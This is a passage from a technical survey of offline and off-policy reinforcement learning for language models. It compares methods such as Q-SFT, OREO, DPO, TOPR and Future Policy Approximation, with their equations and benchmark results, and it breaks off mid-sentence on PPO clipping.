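ILQL's output layers for $Q$ and $V$ start from random weights, so they have to learn from the logged data what the pretrained model's token probabilities already contain. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suggest that this is one reason Q-learning has often done worse than supervised fine-tuning on language tasks, including those in the LMRL-Gym benchmark. They also blame regression towards targets that keep changing.

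Q-SFT stores the values in the token probabilities themselves. It scales the rewards so that no text earns more than 1 in total. A logged token with target value $v$ then gets the weight $v$ in an ordinary supervised loss, and the other $N-1$ tokens share the remaining $1-v$:

$$L = -v \log p(a \mid s) - \frac{1-v}{N-1} \sum_{a' \neq a} \log p(a' \mid s)$$

The trained probability ends up near $v$ times the behaviour policy's probability. If the behaviour policy chose a token 40% of the time and the token is worth 0.5, $p$ is about 0.2. Dividing by the behaviour probability recovers the value, so the backup becomes

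$$v = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_b(a' \mid s')}$$

Hong and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, $p$ never exceeds the true value of a token unless that value is negligible. However, dividing $p$ by the behaviour probability can give a ratio that is far too large when that probability is very small. If 50,000 tokens share a leftover weight of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.00001. For a token with a behaviour probability of one in a billion, the ratio is 10,000, although no true value can exceed 1. The maximum is therefore reliable only among tokens that the behaviour policy might plausibly have chosen.

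They compared Q-SFT with ILQL on three games, using a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, and on household tasks with a model that also takes images:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average reward | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle, average reward | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions, average reward | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld household tasks, mean success over six types | 14% | 10% | 22% |

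The chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so those results don't depend on pretraining. In another test on Twenty Questions, with a tenth of the data, Q-SFT had a significant lead over ILQL for models two and five times as large. This supports the idea that preserving pretrained knowledge matters, although the models were small by current standards.

VerifierQ also uses probabilities as values, but for ranking finished solutions to mathematics problems. After each step of a solution, the critic predicts a "+" or a "−", and the probability of "+" is the step's value. Such a value cannot grow without bound, but it can still be wrong. To keep the targets between 0 and 1 as well, Qi and colleagues halve them:

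$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

They prove that this backup converges if the critic can adjust every value separately, but the proof doesn't cover critics with shared parameters. In the example with A and B, halving reduces the target from $1.98w$ to $0.99w$, so $w$ slowly shrinks, but $w$ would still grow if B's value were $3w$. Halving also reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

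VerifierQ replaces the maximum in Q-learning's backup with an IQL expectile and adds a version of CQL's penalty. Qi and colleagues used a critic with 1.1 billion parameters to choose among up to 256 solutions per problem. It chose better on both GSM8K and MATH than a process reward model, which learns to label each step as right or wrong without any backup. It also beat Q-learning and IQL without the penalty on GSM8K, but on MATH every critic did worse than taking the most common answer. The best expectile setting differed between the two datasets. An epoch of training took about 10 hours, compared with 4 for the process reward model.

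### Removing value estimates from the target

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, removed bootstrapping from the critic's targets without returning to the single-step critic. Their method, OREO, starts from an equation that links the best policy under a KL penalty to its value function:

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

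This holds for every token, including bad ones, because the best policy has already lowered the probability of a bad token by the right amount. Adding up the equations from position $t$ to the end cancels all the later values and leaves

$$V^*(s_t) = R - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $R$ is the final score. OREO trains a critic and a policy together to make the two sides agree on logged texts. The target contains a real score and the policy's own probabilities, but no other value estimate and no maximum over unlogged tokens. It still moves as the policy changes.

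In the table, rejection sampling means fine-tuning on only the successful answers. The ALFWorld tests used a third model, with 2 billion parameters, in rooms that did not appear in training.

| Method | GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | MATH, Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K, DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 68.7 |
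| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 79.1 |

A variant that enforced the equation only for the whole response did worse than the standard version, which suggests that judging individual tokens helped. In one case, the critic's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 at the incorrect line "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80". Using the critic to choose among possible next steps during generation raised accuracy on a subset of MATH by up to 17.9% in relative terms.

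A critic can also keep the maximum but limit it to actions that an agent has tried. In *QLASS*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) let an agent explore each task, then arrange its attempts in a tree that branches where the agent acted differently. They calculate values from the leaves upwards, taking the maximum only over branches in the tree, and then train a network to predict those values. The targets are fixed, so they do not shift with the network's estimates. However, the method needs several continuations from the same point, which an ordinary log does not contain.

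### Do more data and larger networks help?

In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (June 2025), Seohong Park argues that these repairs have not solved the main problem. Park claims that current Q-learning cannot make use of more data and computation on tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, because every backup has a biased target and the biases accumulate over the task. Next-token prediction has no such bias, because its targets are real tokens.

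Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put the argument in exact form. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the critic's estimate at step $t$ and its one-step target. In a deterministic task of $H$ steps whose final value is known, the error in the estimate at step $t$ is

$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{i=t}^{H-1} e_i$$

The error at the start grows with $\sqrt{H}$ if the differences are random and roughly independent, and with $H$ if they all have the same sign. For a text of 2,500 tokens and a typical difference of 0.01, the error is 0.5 in the first case and 25 in the second, while the true value is a probability of success between 0 and 1. The training loss looks tiny in both cases, so it is a poor check on the critic.

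*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, 2025) tested four standard methods, including IQL, on simulated robots, with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than is usual in offline reinforcement learning. The data had enough coverage to make every task solvable, but none of the methods solved all the tasks, and neither larger networks nor longer training fixed this. One of the methods only imitates the data and another learns values without one-step backups, so accumulated bias cannot explain why those two failed.

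Shortening the chain of backups helped in all the experiments, which is stronger evidence. A simple way to shorten it is to use an $n$-step target, which adds up the next $n$ logged rewards before using an estimate. This divides the number of backups by $n$, but it also assumes that the agent will repeat the next few logged actions, including the bad ones. When $n$ covers the whole text, the result is the single-step critic again, with its preference for "The movie was".

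HQL, a method from Xu and colleagues, chooses the length of the target separately at each point. It extends a target through a logged action only if the critic values that action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from an imitation model. In a toy task with known values, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold as the task lengthened from 512 to 4,096 steps. A 64-step target did well on clean data but failed when the data contained mistakes. HQL had the lowest error throughout.

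On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL succeeded 40% of the time after offline training. A million further steps of online training raised this to 74%. On the largest maze for a four-legged robot, success rose from 1% to 87%. The online phase added training time as well as fresh data, but the size of the gains is consistent with the view that even a repaired critic needs training on the results of the actions it rates highly.

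Replies to Park's post mostly accepted the diagnosis or added to it. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* agrees that bias compounds along the chain of backups. A commenter on Hacker News thought it mattered more that the number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the length of a task. An offline critic therefore needs exponentially more data, while an on-policy learner needs accurate values only near its own behaviour. A shortage of data probably does not fully explain Park's results, because the experiments had so much of it. But it is a serious obstacle for text, where no log can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

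Park later proposed abandoning one-step backups. *RL without TD learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that divides a long task into parts and combines their values. Repeated halving reduces a 1,000-step task to single steps in about 10 levels, whereas one-step backups form a chain of 1,000.

### Bellman equations on larger language models

Researchers have since applied value learning to language models with up to 7 billion parameters, but mostly without token-by-token bootstrapping. Applying Q-learning directly to a model's raw outputs doesn't work well, according to *ShiQ* (2025). In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues suspect that developers have avoided value-based methods because repeated bootstrapping is less stable than optimising a policy directly.

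Their method, TBRM, uses the language model itself as the critic. A model's raw output for each token, its logit, serves as $Q$, and $V$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q}$ over the vocabulary. The log-probability of a token is then exactly $Q - V$. TBRM adds up the Bellman errors of all the tokens in a response before squaring them, so the intermediate values cancel:

$$L = \left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + V(x) \right)^2$$

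The loss is zero when π is the best policy under the KL penalty and $V(x)$ equals $\log Z(x)$, the normalising term in the exact solution. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TBRM averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. It also did better than PPO while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found that this loss changes the model even when no response earns a reward, because the starting value of $V(x)$ is generally not zero. Their method, ReVal, subtracts the reference model's value for the same prompt, so the loss starts at zero when no response earns a reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ReVal scored 2.7 points above GRPO on the 2024 AIME and 4.5 points above it on GPQA, a set of science questions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it led by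 4.3 points on GPQA.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the best policy using data from any source, under standard assumptions about what the model can represent. The experiments with TBRM and ReVal were less demanding because both methods kept collecting responses from the model being trained, and ReVal reused only recent ones. An overrated response could therefore still appear in a later batch and get its real score.

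## Can offline training work without a critic?

Offline training can work without a critic because the logged answers and their scores are enough to train on. This avoids the inflated value estimates of Q-learning, but the developer must decide how to handle the bad answers. Ignoring them keeps training stable but wastes part of the log. Training the model to make them less likely can get more out of the log, but it can also ruin the model.

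### Learning only from good answers

Filtered fine-tuning ignores the bad answers. Its loss is lowest when the model produces the selected answers as often as they occur in the filtered log, so training doesn't push the model beyond that point. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out two drawbacks. On hard problems, most generated answers are wrong, and the compute used to generate them is wasted. A model that only imitates also stays close to the behaviour policy, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

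GOLD, the method that Pang and He proposed in 2020, gives the logged tokens different weights. It starts from the policy gradient and corrects for the source of the text with an importance ratio at each token. Nobody knows the probability with which a human author chose a word, so Pang and He treat it as a constant and drop it. The gradient for a logged token $a$ becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

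where $\hat{Q}$ is a score for the next few tokens. In the best version, the score is the sum of the probabilities that an ordinary fine-tuned model gives to those tokens. Fine-tuning has the same formula without the factors π and $\hat{Q}$. GOLD therefore puts more weight on tokens that the model already considers likely, and less on tokens it finds surprising. The scores are never negative, so it doesn't push any logged text down.

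Pang and He tested GOLD on writing questions about a passage. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written question, rose from 14.23 with fine-tuning to 16.10 with GOLD. Perplexity on held-out human questions, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse, also rose, from 29 to 158. A few tokens with near-zero probability can raise perplexity sharply because it depends on the average log-probability. The GOLD model predicted more tokens almost perfectly but gave the hard ones very low probability.

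Pang and He describe this as trading recall for precision. The model covers fewer of the things a person might write, but what it writes is more reliable. When they sampled each word from the 20 most likely instead of always taking the top one, the fine-tuned model's BLEU score fell from 14.1 to 10.1, while GOLD's fell only from 16.1 to 15.4. The tradeoff was milder with BART, a stronger pretrained model, where GOLD raised BLEU from 20.68 to 21.98 and perplexity from 5.96 to 7.67. Human judges preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 28.5%. Pang and He expect GOLD to be less suitable for creative writing, where variety matters.

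A-LoL, which Baheti and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses scores for whole texts. It predicts the score the reference model would get on a prompt and subtracts this from the logged text's score to get an advantage. It discards texts with a negative advantage and weights the rest by their advantage and importance ratio. The prediction is a value estimate, but it serves only as a baseline and involves no bootstrapping.

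Weighting by the model's own probabilities is still in use for learning from a stronger model's answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, multiply each token's fine-tuning loss by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}}{\pi_{\text{student}} + \pi_{\text{teacher}}}$$

With a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 58.0% with plain imitation to 62.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly, from 83.5% to 83.0%. Before training, the student scored 60.2% on MATH500 when given the same reasoning instructions as the teacher, so plain imitation had lowered its accuracy.

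### Learning from pairs

DPO also uses the worse answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of that solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log Z \right)$$

Here $r$ and the two probabilities belong to one answer $y$, while $Z$ depends only on the prompt $x$.

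Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The usual model of preferences, $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, so $Z$ cancels. Let $h$ be the gap between the two log ratios:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

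DPO uses the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, but the reward comes from the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as existing methods, including PPO.

Each update raises $\log \pi(y_w)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l)$ with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which shrinks slowly as the gap $h$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap must reach 22 nats before the weight falls from $\beta/2$ to $\beta/10$. If the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 20%, raising it to 100% adds only 1.6 nats to the gap. The remaining 20.4 nats must come from making the rejected answer about 700 million times less likely.

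When each pair has a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a finite target instead:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. Both losses depend only on the gap, so the preferred answer's log-probability can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

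### Pushing down has no floor

The most direct way to use bad answers is to run the policy gradient on the log as if the current policy had written it. If good answers score +1 and bad ones −1, training then maximises

$$\sum_{\text{good}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{\text{bad}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

where μ is the behaviour policy. The first sum has a maximum, where the model imitates the good answers. The second has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. A model can therefore raise the objective as far as it likes by making one bad answer ever less likely.

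The gradient doesn't slow this down. Treat each answer as one option with its own raw score $z$, which the model turns into a probability π. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial z} = 1 - \pi, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z} = \pi(1-\pi)$$

| Probability of the bad answer | Push from the log-probability | Push from the plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
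| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The push from the log-probability grows slightly as the answer becomes rarer, while the push from the plain probability shrinks toward zero. Online training also uses the log-probability, but it seldom samples a rare answer, so the average push is π(1−π), the same as in the last column. Offline training reuses the same bad answer from the log in every epoch, however unlikely that answer has become.

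Le Roux and colleagues tested offline training without a critic on GSM8K, using 16 answers per training question that Llama 3 8B generated before training began. The unmodified policy gradient improved accuracy at first, but accuracy collapsed as the policy moved away from the model that generated the data. By the end, most outputs contained no answer that a program could read.

### Collapse on logged programs

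Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, used this kind of loss on programs written by people. They took 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, an archive of code submissions and the results of running them. Each submission received a score from +1 for passing all tests to −1 for not compiling. They compared submissions in groups of four, each with at least one success and one failure, and used the group average as the baseline. They trained for ten epochs on a single A100 GPU and tested the models on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems.

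| Model | Before | Best epoch | After ten epochs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 2% | 35 min |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 0% | 2 h 32 min |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 57% | 2 h 45 min |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 0% | 2 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 11% | 5 h 32 min |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 0% | 6 h 23 min |

The gains took little compute, but most of them didn't last. Three of the six models ended at zero, and only DeepSeek 1.3B, which had gained almost nothing, kept its best score. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, the smallest Qwen model responded to one problem by repeating it and adding stray words, so it still had to learn to answer with a program. The best-epoch scores are also the highest of ten on the same test, so they somewhat overstate the performance a developer should expect.

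The variance of the logged tokens' log-probabilities was a warning sign of the collapse. It stayed under 0.12 with learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or below, but ended at 3,224 and 4,095 in two runs that collapsed to zero. A variance of 3,224 corresponds to a standard deviation of 57 nats, so the models had made some tokens extremely unlikely, as expected with a loss that has no lower bound. The variance of the advantages, by contrast, hardly changed.

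Developers can't tell exactly when to stop training from variance alone, because it also rose while the models were improving, and runs in which it stayed low throughout learned little. Anand and colleagues therefore suggest watching it alongside the gap between the raw scores of the model's top-scoring token and the logged token. This gap started near zero, which they take as evidence that human code is effectively on-policy for a model pretrained on human code. It then grew for both successful and failed programs, usually faster for the failed ones. Swapping in different submissions to the same problems brought the gap back to nearly zero and raised the smallest model's score from 42% to 46%.

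### Where the freed probability goes

If every answer had its own independent score, lowering a bad answer's score would raise the probabilities of the others in proportion to their current values, so the most likely alternative would gain the most. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so their probabilities can change in very different ways.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed this with DPO on a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

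Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has a list of the same length for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists term by term and adds the results. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. In an invented example with two numbers per list, let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −1). If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (0, −1), since the part they share cancels. Adding this difference to the hidden state lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

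For longer answers, a similar effect depends on the model's hidden states along the two texts. Razin and colleagues used these states to calculate a similarity score for each pair of answers. Training on pairs with high scores lowered the probability of preferred answers the most, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect, although earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

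The researchers then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or not. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model had written its own data, so training on text from another source can't have caused the drop. Preferred answers also lost probability when they replaced DPO with IPO.

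Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop, and it raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers did. This filtering suits refusals, where good and bad answers are easy to tell apart, but it is harder to apply to mathematics, where right and wrong solutions often match for most of their length.

### Lowering the baseline

The remedies of 2025 change the loss rather than the data. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, change only the baseline $V$ in

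$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[(r(y) - V) \log \pi(y)\right]$$

Online, the baseline affects only the noise. Offline, it also determines which policy training ends with. If $V$ is below the log's average score, and each answer has its own adjustable score, training converges to

$$\pi(y) \propto \max\big(0,\; \mu(y)(r(y) - V) - \tau\big)$$

where τ is the constant that makes the probabilities consistent. The table applies this to the four logged answers to "What is 15% of 80?", which score 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 and average 0.25. It assumes that the model can write nothing else.

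| Baseline | "12" | Each answer scoring 0.2 | "1,200" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 34% | 24% | 19% | 0.30 |
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 11% | 0% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

Training with a very low baseline $V$ amounts to imitating the log, and raising the baseline concentrates the policy on fewer answers. Once the baseline reaches the average score, the policy generally collapses onto the single answer with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$, which may be a common decent answer rather than a rare excellent one. Arnal and colleagues argue that this loss of variety leads to severe overfitting in a language model, because training on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

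In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MATH with scores of +1 and −1. The model that generated the samples was updated every 250 steps, so the experiment was semi-online rather than offline. All seven runs that used the average score as the baseline collapsed, but lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable.

Lowering the baseline $V$ by δ adds $\delta \log \pi(y)$ for every logged answer, good or bad, which is equivalent to adding some imitation through ordinary fine-tuning on the whole log with weight δ. Both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret it this way. In a separate off-policy test in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a lowered baseline averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9 points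 higher than GRPO on MATH500 but lower on AMC23 and both years of the AIME.

### Letting failures fade

TOPR, the method of Le Roux and colleagues, treats good and bad answers differently. A good answer gets the ordinary fine-tuning update, however unlikely it currently is. A bad answer gets the update

$$-\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right) \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The weight on a bad answer starts at 1 when the model generated its own training data, and it falls in proportion to the answer's probability. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, its weight is 0.01. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit with this weighting, and that it has no upper limit if the weight on bad answers cannot fall to zero. REGEN, the method for recycling old rollouts, weights its failures on the same principle.

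On the GSM8K data where training with the unmodified policy gradient failed, TOPR kept improving and ended well ahead of DPO. PPO made little progress, because its loss stops producing a gradient for most answers once their probabilities have changed by more than 20%. TOPR also did substantially better when it trained on the wrong answers too, leaving fewer questions for which the model rarely or never found the right answer.

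Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between good and bad answers. Changing the baseline to $c$ changes the effective share of good answers from $p$ to

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(1-c)}{1 + (1-2p)\,c}$$

On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy was highest when the effective share was about 10% to 20%. For a log in which half the answers are correct, a share of 15% requires a baseline of +0.7, well above the average score of zero. Arnal and colleagues instead recommend a baseline below the average. The results are compatible because the two methods use different losses. Extra emphasis on failures destroys the model unless the loss includes a fading weight, which makes the failures useful.

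TOPR also worked on a different task, judging whether mathematical solutions are right. Le Roux and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to produce 480,000 examples of these judgements, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Much of the gain came from learning the required format, since the share of judgements that a program couldn't parse fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

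### Long answers

An answer of thousands of tokens has a vanishingly small probability, so a loss on its plain probability would produce almost no gradient. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_i R_i\, \pi(y_i \mid x_i)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $R_i$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens.

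Lu and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on 666,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. This model wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 hard questions. They removed questions whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, and correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens. That left 30,215 samples, 14,512 of them correct, and they trained the model on these for 800 steps, or about 3.4 passes through the data. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 AIME and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 AIME.

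Each test has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one and a half extra problems on the 2024 test and less than half a problem on the 2025 test. Drawing 32 answers per problem reduces sampling noise, but the set of problems is still small. The new model also wrote longer answers, averaging 39,835 tokens on the 2025 test, up from 25,993. Lu and colleagues describe their method as more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they report no GRPO run from the same starting model. Their data was unusually favourable for offline training, since the starting model had written all of it and could already solve most of the test problems. They acknowledge that the method suits models that are already strong.

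The geometric mean of the token probabilities limits updates less than the plain probability does. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the total log-probability has to fall by 693 nats before the weight halves. A single token can drop from 50% to one in a billion while lowering the weight by only 2%, so training keeps pushing that token down almost as hard as before. PCL-Reasoner's stability may therefore come more from its short training and low learning rate than from its loss.

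Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, tested the same loss over longer runs and found that training can collapse. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, correct and incorrect answers both became steadily less likely, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped at around step 14,000. They attribute this to shared tokens. A right and a wrong solution may contain the same symbols and intermediate steps, so making the wrong one less likely also makes parts of the right one less likely. The weight on the wrong answer eventually shrinks, but only after the right answer has become less likely too.

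Their method, Future Policy Approximation, weights each answer by a guess at its probability later in training. It takes the change in the raw token scores since the reference model and extends it by a factor λ:

$$\hat{\pi} \propto \pi^{1+\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\lambda}$$

Suppose a token in a wrong answer has fallen from 50% to 40%, and one alternative token has gained the difference. With λ at 2, the estimate is 23%, so training pushes the wrong answer down less strongly well before the token's actual probability falls that far. Oh and colleagues checked the estimate on a real run by extending the policy at step 5,000 in this way. The KL divergence between the extended policy and the actual policy at step 20,000 was 0.67, compared with 12.69 without the extension.

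The comparison used the same data for each offline method, with eight answers per MATH problem from each starting model. The scores are averages over seven sets of mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Geometric-mean loss | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
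| The same with Future Policy Approximation | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

Further tests on the Qwen3 model suggest that wrong answers are the main source of trouble. Applying the new weights only to wrong answers raised the average from 46.3 to 47.9, while applying them only to right answers lowered it to 18.6. Simply halving the penalty for wrong answers lowered the average to 45.1, so the timing of the reduction mattered as well as its size. Adding a KL penalty to the original loss gave an average of 48.4.

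On programming benchmarks, the improvement over the geometric-mean loss was smaller, from 40.8 to 41.6 with Qwen3-4B-Base. Oh and colleagues also timed their method against DAPO on two H200 GPUs. Their method reached 73% on MATH500 in about 3 hours, including one hour to generate the data, while DAPO took about 17 hours to reach a similar score.

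## How old can the training data be?

Online training also uses old data, though rarely as old as a fixed dataset. Developers generate responses in large batches to keep their hardware busy, then split each batch into smaller ones for successive updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) gives four updates per batch as a common choice for GRPO. By the fourth update, the policy is three updates ahead of the version that generated the responses. This lag is called staleness, and asynchronous systems increase it.

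The staleness of the training data can range from zero to the length of the whole run, at which point training is offline. A developer who wants cheaper training needs to know how stale the data can get before the model learns less or collapses.

### Equal weights, unequal probabilities

Even a batch generated with the newest weights may not be strictly on-policy, because the generating and training programs carry out the same calculations differently (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*).

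Rounding is one cause. Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding a token's raw score of about 20 can shift it by 0.06 and change its probability by up to about 6%. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different probabilities. Pardinas and colleagues compute the last layer of their model in a 32-bit format in both programs and leave the rest in BF16.

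In mixture-of-experts models, training can be seriously damaged when the trainer and the generator choose different sub-networks. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with DAPO. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while its gradients grew about a hundredfold. Making the trainer reuse the generator's choice of sub-networks prevented part of the damage.

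### Why exact correction fails on long texts

The standard way to learn from another policy's samples is importance sampling. If μ is the policy that wrote the data, then for any quantity $f$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

If the current policy π would write an answer 20% of the time and the old copy μ wrote it 10% of the time, importance sampling counts each occurrence in the old data twice. Weighting each old response's contribution to the policy gradient this way gives the correct gradient on average, provided that μ could have written every response π might write.

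For a language model, the importance ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 at every token gives a product of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. The problem remains when token ratios vary in both directions, as they do in practice. If their logarithms are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average importance ratio of a 1,000-token response is still 1, but half of the responses have a ratio below 0.007, and a few with enormous ratios dominate the average. By the usual rule of thumb, about 22,000 old responses are then worth one fresh response.

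Practical methods therefore give up exact correction and accept some bias in return for less noise.

### Token ratios and clipping

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio $w$ and never multiply the ratios together, so a token with a ratio of 1.01 has a weight of 1.01 however long the response is. This introduces bias because it ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that token. If the current policy is a thousand times less likely than the old copy to write the first sentence of a response, exact correction would divide the weight of every later token by a thousand, but token ratios leave those weights near 1.

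Li and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most proportional to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log ratios of all the tokens. This factor is about 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1, and about 22,000 when $D$ is 10. The actual error can be much smaller, but the limit guarantees little for long responses, because keeping $D$ at 0.1 over 1,000 tokens would require each token's probability to change by only 0.01% on average.

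PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximise

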